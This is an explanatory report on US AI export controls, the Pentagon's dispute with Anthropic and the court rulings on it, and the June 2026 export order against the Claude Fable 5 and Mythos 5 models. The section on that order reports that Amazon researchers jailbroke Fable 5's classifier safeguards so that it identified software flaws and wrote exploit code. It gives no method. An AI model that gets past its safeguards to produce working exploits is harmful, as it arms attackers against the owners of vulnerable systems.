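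The control exempted open-weight models. It also let foreign customers use closed models through their developers' services, and the government did not restrict that access until its order of June 2026.

American partners, allies and industry protested. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, and the European Commission objected to the split. Seven Republican senators wrote in April 2025 that the rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

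The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of it became binding on companies. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. The framework remained legally in force, however. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the department had only stopped enforcing the framework, and that this decision was a rule it should have submitted to Congress. The bureau formally removed the framework, including 4E091, the control on model weights, in November 2026. It had never enforced that control, so the episode offers no evidence on whether such a control would work.

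### Bargaining over the H200

The Trump administration next allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that earlier rules had blocked. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that the United States still bars from sale to China. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed on an arrangement in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licensing terms.

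Until then, the bureau had presumed it would refuse such sales. It now agreed to consider each application for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The seller had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and could ship no more than half as many chips to China as it had shipped to customers in the United States. A laboratory headquartered in the United States had to test samples in the country before export. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and applicants had to list remote users from China and several other countries. The bureau still presumed it would refuse sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

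By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue as the chips passed through the United States.

These were large allowances. If 75,000 H200s ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common rough assumption for training, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. One buyer could therefore have trained a model with as much computation as those whose weights the previous administration had tried to keep out of China.

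Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the H200 was a generation old and that selling it to China kept revenue and jobs in the United States. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the sales threatened the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve applications faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

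The Chinese government was the bigger obstacle. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee writes that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials debated whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that Chinese chips could not yet do, but security officials would accept them only for a short time while China built up its own industry. Another contributor, Aidan Powers-Riggs, writes that Taiwan's place in the supply chain made the purchases even harder for Beijing to accept.

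None of the newly cleared buyers had received an H200 by mid-May. By July the United States had licensed more buyers, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Even so, Kessler told Congress that month that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company's allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

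Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the 750,000 that ten allowances of 75,000 would permit. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them and had excluded further sales from its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US government had not withdrawn its approval.

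### The rule of November 2026

The controls on physical chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

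Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations on the same assumptions as before. The threshold therefore covers customers far smaller than frontier developers, including many that only want to run models.

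Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers there with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

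The United States has abandoned the Diffusion Framework's worldwide tiers and its control on model weights, but it still applies its rules to foreign-made chips worldwide. It continues to bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. It permits some H200 sales to China, but Nvidia no longer sells that chip there. The government has also begun to restrict chip rentals.

### What reached China

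The most direct evidence of the controls' effect would be the shares of the world's computing power that American and Chinese companies can use. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of about ninety per cent combines the two countries, so it does not measure the gap between them. Even a breakdown by location would not count chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents as part of China's share.

No one has a firm count of smuggled chips. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has investigated possible false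 declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to an executive who had run Megaspeed.

Renting chips may have mattered more than smuggling them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The evidence is indirect, but if it is right, the controls often moved Chinese developers' use of American chips abroad instead of preventing it. Developers that rent chips are still in a weaker position than those that own them, because the supplier can cut off access, as the November rule now requires in many cases.

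China's other source of chips is its own factories. In December 2024 Sam Winter-Levy wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that few of the advanced chips they produced worked and that China could not make enough for its own needs. James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market by August 2026, but a larger market share does not necessarily mean higher output. If a country buys 70 foreign chips and 30 domestic ones, and its government then blocks the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 30 to 100 per cent even if domestic output stays the same.

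Chinese developers have meanwhile complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The DigiChina contributors still described a shortage of computing power in May 2026. Claiming a shortage can help developers win government support or excuse a weaker model, but their willingness to buy H200s when their own government discouraged it suggests that the shortage was real.

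### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters say the controls gave the United States more time. If AI systems are about to change the balance of power, even a short delay may matter a great deal. Winter-Levy reports that people who expect such abrupt breakthroughs tend to favour tight control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has lobbied for chip controls, but the shortages also support his argument.

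Critics answer that the controls gave China a reason to replace American suppliers. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British manufacturers. They also cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors grow. Ding and Dafoe had warned of the same risk with chipmaking equipment. Triolo cites DeepSeek's progress and China's retaliatory restrictions on rare earths, which Western manufacturers need for magnets and motors. He estimates that the controls will cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and expects this loss to weaken American research.

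Lost revenue is the less convincing part of this case while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it does not sell to China. Colette Kress, who replaced Huang as acting chief executive, said that orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's overall revenue from the November rule. The investment bank Jefferies still expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

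The H200 sales were close to a test of both arguments. Chinese companies still wanted this older American chip in 2026, nearly four years after the first controls, so domestic chips had not fully replaced it. This supports the claim that the controls bought time. But the Chinese government held back most of the chips even when the United States was willing to sell, which suggests that relaxing the controls will no longer do much to slow China's switch to domestic chips. The controls may not have caused this policy, since China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first rules, and might have pursued independence anyway.

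Several kinds of data would help to separate the two effects:

- **Factory output.** Quarterly figures for working Chinese AI chips, starting before 2022, would show whether growth sped up after the controls. Ordinary chips that the rules left alone would make a useful comparison, because general state support should have raised the output of both.
- **Training records.** Knowing which chips trained each Chinese model, and where, would show how much depended on smuggling, renting or domestic supply.
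- **Rental prices.** If the same computing power costs much more in China than abroad, the controls are still causing a shortage.

The controls may have both slowed Chinese developers for several years and given Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. If so, the American advantage would shrink as Chinese factories improved.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy's article sorts the options for exporting American AI into three strategies. One is control, under which the United States would share advanced chips and model weights only with a small group of allies. Supporters of this strategy fear that a host government could steal weights from a data centre on its territory or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also fear that the race would become more reckless if more countries were at the frontier.

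Under a strategy of diffusion, American companies would sell as widely and quickly as possible. Changing cloud suppliers is expensive, so the first seller in a market may keep its customers. Supporters tend to expect AI to spread slowly, and therefore think a country gains more from using it widely than from having it first. They worry that countries denied chips would stop cooperating on AI safety.

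A strategy of leverage makes access conditional. The AI policy analysts Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe have proposed using such conditions to obtain safety and security commitments, such as reporting AI incidents and protecting weights from theft. Others would ask for concessions on trade or military bases. Such bargains take time. Microsoft complained about long waits for licences for its partnership with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. A government that overestimates how much others need its chips may also lose customers to China.

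The Diffusion Framework, despite its name, combined control with leverage, since Tier 2 countries could negotiate for more chips. The American AI Exports Program, which began with the White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is close to a pure strategy of diffusion. It helps companies sell AI packages abroad. Each package includes hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* calls the program in some ways an alternative to the Diffusion Framework, but one that only promotes exports. Officials have since added financing, including a World Bank fund, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*.

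The November rule tightens controls, even for some of the countries where American companies hope to sell. The bureau now lists Singapore and Brazil among five countries it considers risky. Winter-Levy had warned that country-by-country limits could become a public ranking of how much the United States trusts each government.

With China, the United States has used chip controls mainly as trade leverage. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change within two months because of trade talks, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Trump also suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to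 avoid a "blow up" with China.

Triolo argues that the controls have blocked any international agreement on AI safety, because no such agreement can work without China. Trump and Xi Jinping still discussed both H200s and AI safeguards in May 2026, but they signed nothing on AI. The published terms of the H200 sales gave the American government a share of the revenue and some checks on the buyers, but did not require China to limit its own frontier models or disclose anything about them.

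## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The American government restricts exports and also wants frontier models for its own military, which has to get them from private developers who attach conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its conditions, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

### What the contracts gave the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounted the history of the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found most of it undisputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms.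 In July 2025, its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

This arrangement was procurement on the ladder of appropriation, but it gave the Pentagon a lot of practical control. Once Claude Gov was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers had to test any new version before it could replace the old one, though the government still depended on Anthropic to train it.

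The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's usage policy. The military version allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition on Claude Gov.

### How the dispute unfolded

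In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but wanted to keep the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do what it now can with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

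That month an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it.

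Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

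### What a designation does

Hegseth used two laws. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude a supplier from their information technology more broadly. Under either law, the exclusion can extend to subcontractors, so a company that builds Claude into a product for the Pentagon has to remove it. Neither law stops that company from using Claude in unrelated work. Hegseth forbade this in his announcement, but government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do so.

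Customers reacted before the legal limits were clear. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March limited the damage, so nobody can check that estimate against actual losses. But the 2018 designation stayed in force. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

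The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### The two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because Congress requires cases under the 2018 Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation under the Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict.

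Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreements over contract terms. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government no longer defended that claim in court. Lin also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond and had not shown that it had considered milder measures.

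Lin's finding of unconstitutional retaliation rested mainly on the government's own words. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had not treated the usage restrictions as a security risk in the two years they had been in place. Lin also thought officials could not have seriously feared sabotage if they were threatening to compel the company to supply them and still negotiating a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

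On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the wider wording of the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this required no bad motive. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one such incident, which Lin also considered, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

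Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber". This argument is stronger than the one in Michael's memorandum, because a military that wants current AI has to keep returning to the developer. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, so it would have some chance of finding an unwanted restriction.

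The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that officials acted only when it refused a term they considered essential. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. The timing cannot settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract and a public criticism. The scope of the measures is better evidence. The appeals court was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin was reviewing a ban that covered agencies with no part in national security, which is hard to explain by a military contract term.

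Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion by deception. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, she objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thought unreasonable. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. She did not decide the free speech question.

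The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Lin found the government-wide ban unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

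### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. The government argues that because Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions is making public policy by contract. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception, which could be dangerous in combat. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses while military missions depend on it.

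Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions. It argued that a seller may say what its product is fit for, and that its engineers knew how Claude failed. A truck manufacturer can likewise set a weight limit without taking over military decisions. The surveillance restriction needs a different defence, because Anthropic feared that Claude would be too effective at surveillance. The company argued that existing law on surveillance left a gap, and it was unwilling to provide a tool for exploiting it. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a product that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

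A supplier's refusal amounts to a veto only if nobody else can provide something comparable, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. That weakens the claim that Anthropic was seizing control of operations, but it does not resolve the worry that subcontractors' products might contain a restriction the Pentagon had not noticed.

### Other ways to compel a developer

The government can use a designation to punish or exclude a company, but not to make it supply anything. Most of the government's other tools have the same limitation.

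| Tool | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary purchasing** | Make "all lawful uses" a condition of sale | Force an unwilling company to sell |
| **Debarment** | Exclude a company from federal contracts, after notice and a chance to respond | Give the government use of the model |
| **Defense Production Act: priority orders** | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Clearly override the seller's usual terms, or require a new product |
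| **Defense Production Act: information powers** | Require companies to report on their work | Give the government use of the model |
| **Seizure** | Put the company or its property under state control | Go ahead without authority from Congress, or take property without compensation |

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closest to what Hegseth wanted. The Biden administration had used the act's information-gathering powers to require the safety-test reports in Executive Order 14110. A priority order would have gone much further. However, the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that Anthropic negotiated different policies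 for different customers.

The rules suggest that a developer may be able to reject a priority order to remove restrictions trained into a model. Removing them may require a new model, and a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply. This would probably have mattered less for Claude Gov. Its two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so an order for the existing model on new terms would have needed no retraining. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide how far the Act reaches.

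### What follows for other developers and for promises abroad

Other developers probably accepted broader terms than Anthropic did, although the evidence is indirect. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" wording in all new AI contracts, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, but his complaint suggests that OpenAI had agreed some safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

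Military use of frontier AI therefore did not depend on Anthropic's consent. The dispute provides no evidence about proliferation, because the designation did not restrict foreign customers. The government restricted them separately, in the export order of June 2026.

The lawsuits concerned domestic law, so any consequences for international agreement must be inferred. If the United States promised other governments that humans would control decisions to use force, as some states have done in a summit statement, that promise would apply under a contract for "all lawful uses" only if it became binding in American law. If it remained a political declaration, a later administration could abandon it without breaking the contract, and a supplier that objected would risk designation.

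Supplier restrictions would have been at best a modest safeguard for such a promise. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so it could not have told a foreign government whether the Pentagon was complying. It could have publicly refused to supply the next version, which would at least have alerted other countries to a change of policy. The same power over suppliers would also help a government that wanted to keep its word. But a rival government would still need a way to check what the military was doing, and these contracts did not provide one.

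## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's designation had left Anthropic free to sell Claude abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required an export licence for the company's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for every user within hours. The controls lasted 18 days and were the first the United States had used to restrict access to a running AI model.

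### From release to return

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company withheld it from the public. It offered Mythos first to 12 companies and then to about 40 more, which used it to repair their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on general sale. These safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

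Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

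Accounts of Friday 12 June agree that officials pressed Anthropic for a withdrawal before they ordered one, but differ on how long they spent asking and how much they told the company. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter relaying Politico's reporting, describes three calls in which Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to removing the model.

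The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

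Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July; the 30 June return date in some press accounts is when the controls legally ended.

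### Why the government acted

The government's official reason for the order is the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Officials told Amodei that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings.

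Anthropic later tested the findings and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom the company had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion because the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

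Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, weak safeguards alone do not seem enough to justify the order.

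A second explanation is Anthropic's choice of partners. The Washington Post reported that the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and that it added about 50 more after officials approved the list. Anthropic took several days to name the additions, and the administration began reviewing export controls in the meantime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China.

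This account explains some things that the jailbreak does not. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as one of the legal grounds, and his second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for American institutions first. Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic had already cut off the Korean company at the government's request, days before the order. There is also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press cautions that it comes from a single source.

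Some observers saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune (2026), and an official told Axios that no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers at first, so Anthropic was not the only developer that officials restrained. However, OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order after release.

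The government almost certainly acted when it did because of Amazon's report. The dispute over partners helps explain why security officials were ready to move so fast and why they included Mythos 5. The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial, but months of hostility had probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances.

### Whether prompting a model exports anything

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department license exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Under its regulations, the department can use an "is-informed" letter to notify a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said the letters do not need approval from the State,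 Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows officials to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but calls it unprecedented to apply the second provision to every foreign person in every country.

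The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian engineer on a temporary visa read controlled source code in California counts as an export to India. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

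It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received any controlled technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the government might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, and not ordinary customers.
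- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for an attack might qualify if the attack required controlled software. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular kinds of answer.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted in practice, and its legal basis is the weakest.

The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

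The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, and so might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a precedent that weakens this argument in the department's own rules. The rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A 2016 rule also says that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The comparison with object code favours the critics, though a court might think that distillation is easier and more common than reconstructing source code.

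Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It said that losing Fable 5 had harmed its business and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that the model and its outputs might count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate need for an injunction. It is unclear what then became of the suit. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the legal question as unsettled.

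### Who lost access, and to what

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 a little over three days after it went on sale. The company described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", though far fewer may have tried it in that time.

| Users | Model | Access lost | Access restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and businesses worldwide | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July |
| More than 100 approved American institutions | Mythos 5 | 12 June | From 26 June |
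| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | 12 June | Still under discussion on 30 June |

Some international partners were therefore still waiting to regain access after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government over when to readmit them, so even without a formal order, officials kept some influence over who could use the models.

The shutdown interrupted businesses that had built the models into their work. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some stopped in the middle of tasks, and that customers usually had no contractual remedy because the supplier was obeying the law. Customers could not know how long the interruption would last. FutureSearch's forecasts during the shutdown put the median date for Fable 5's return at 22 July, with a range that ran to January 2027.

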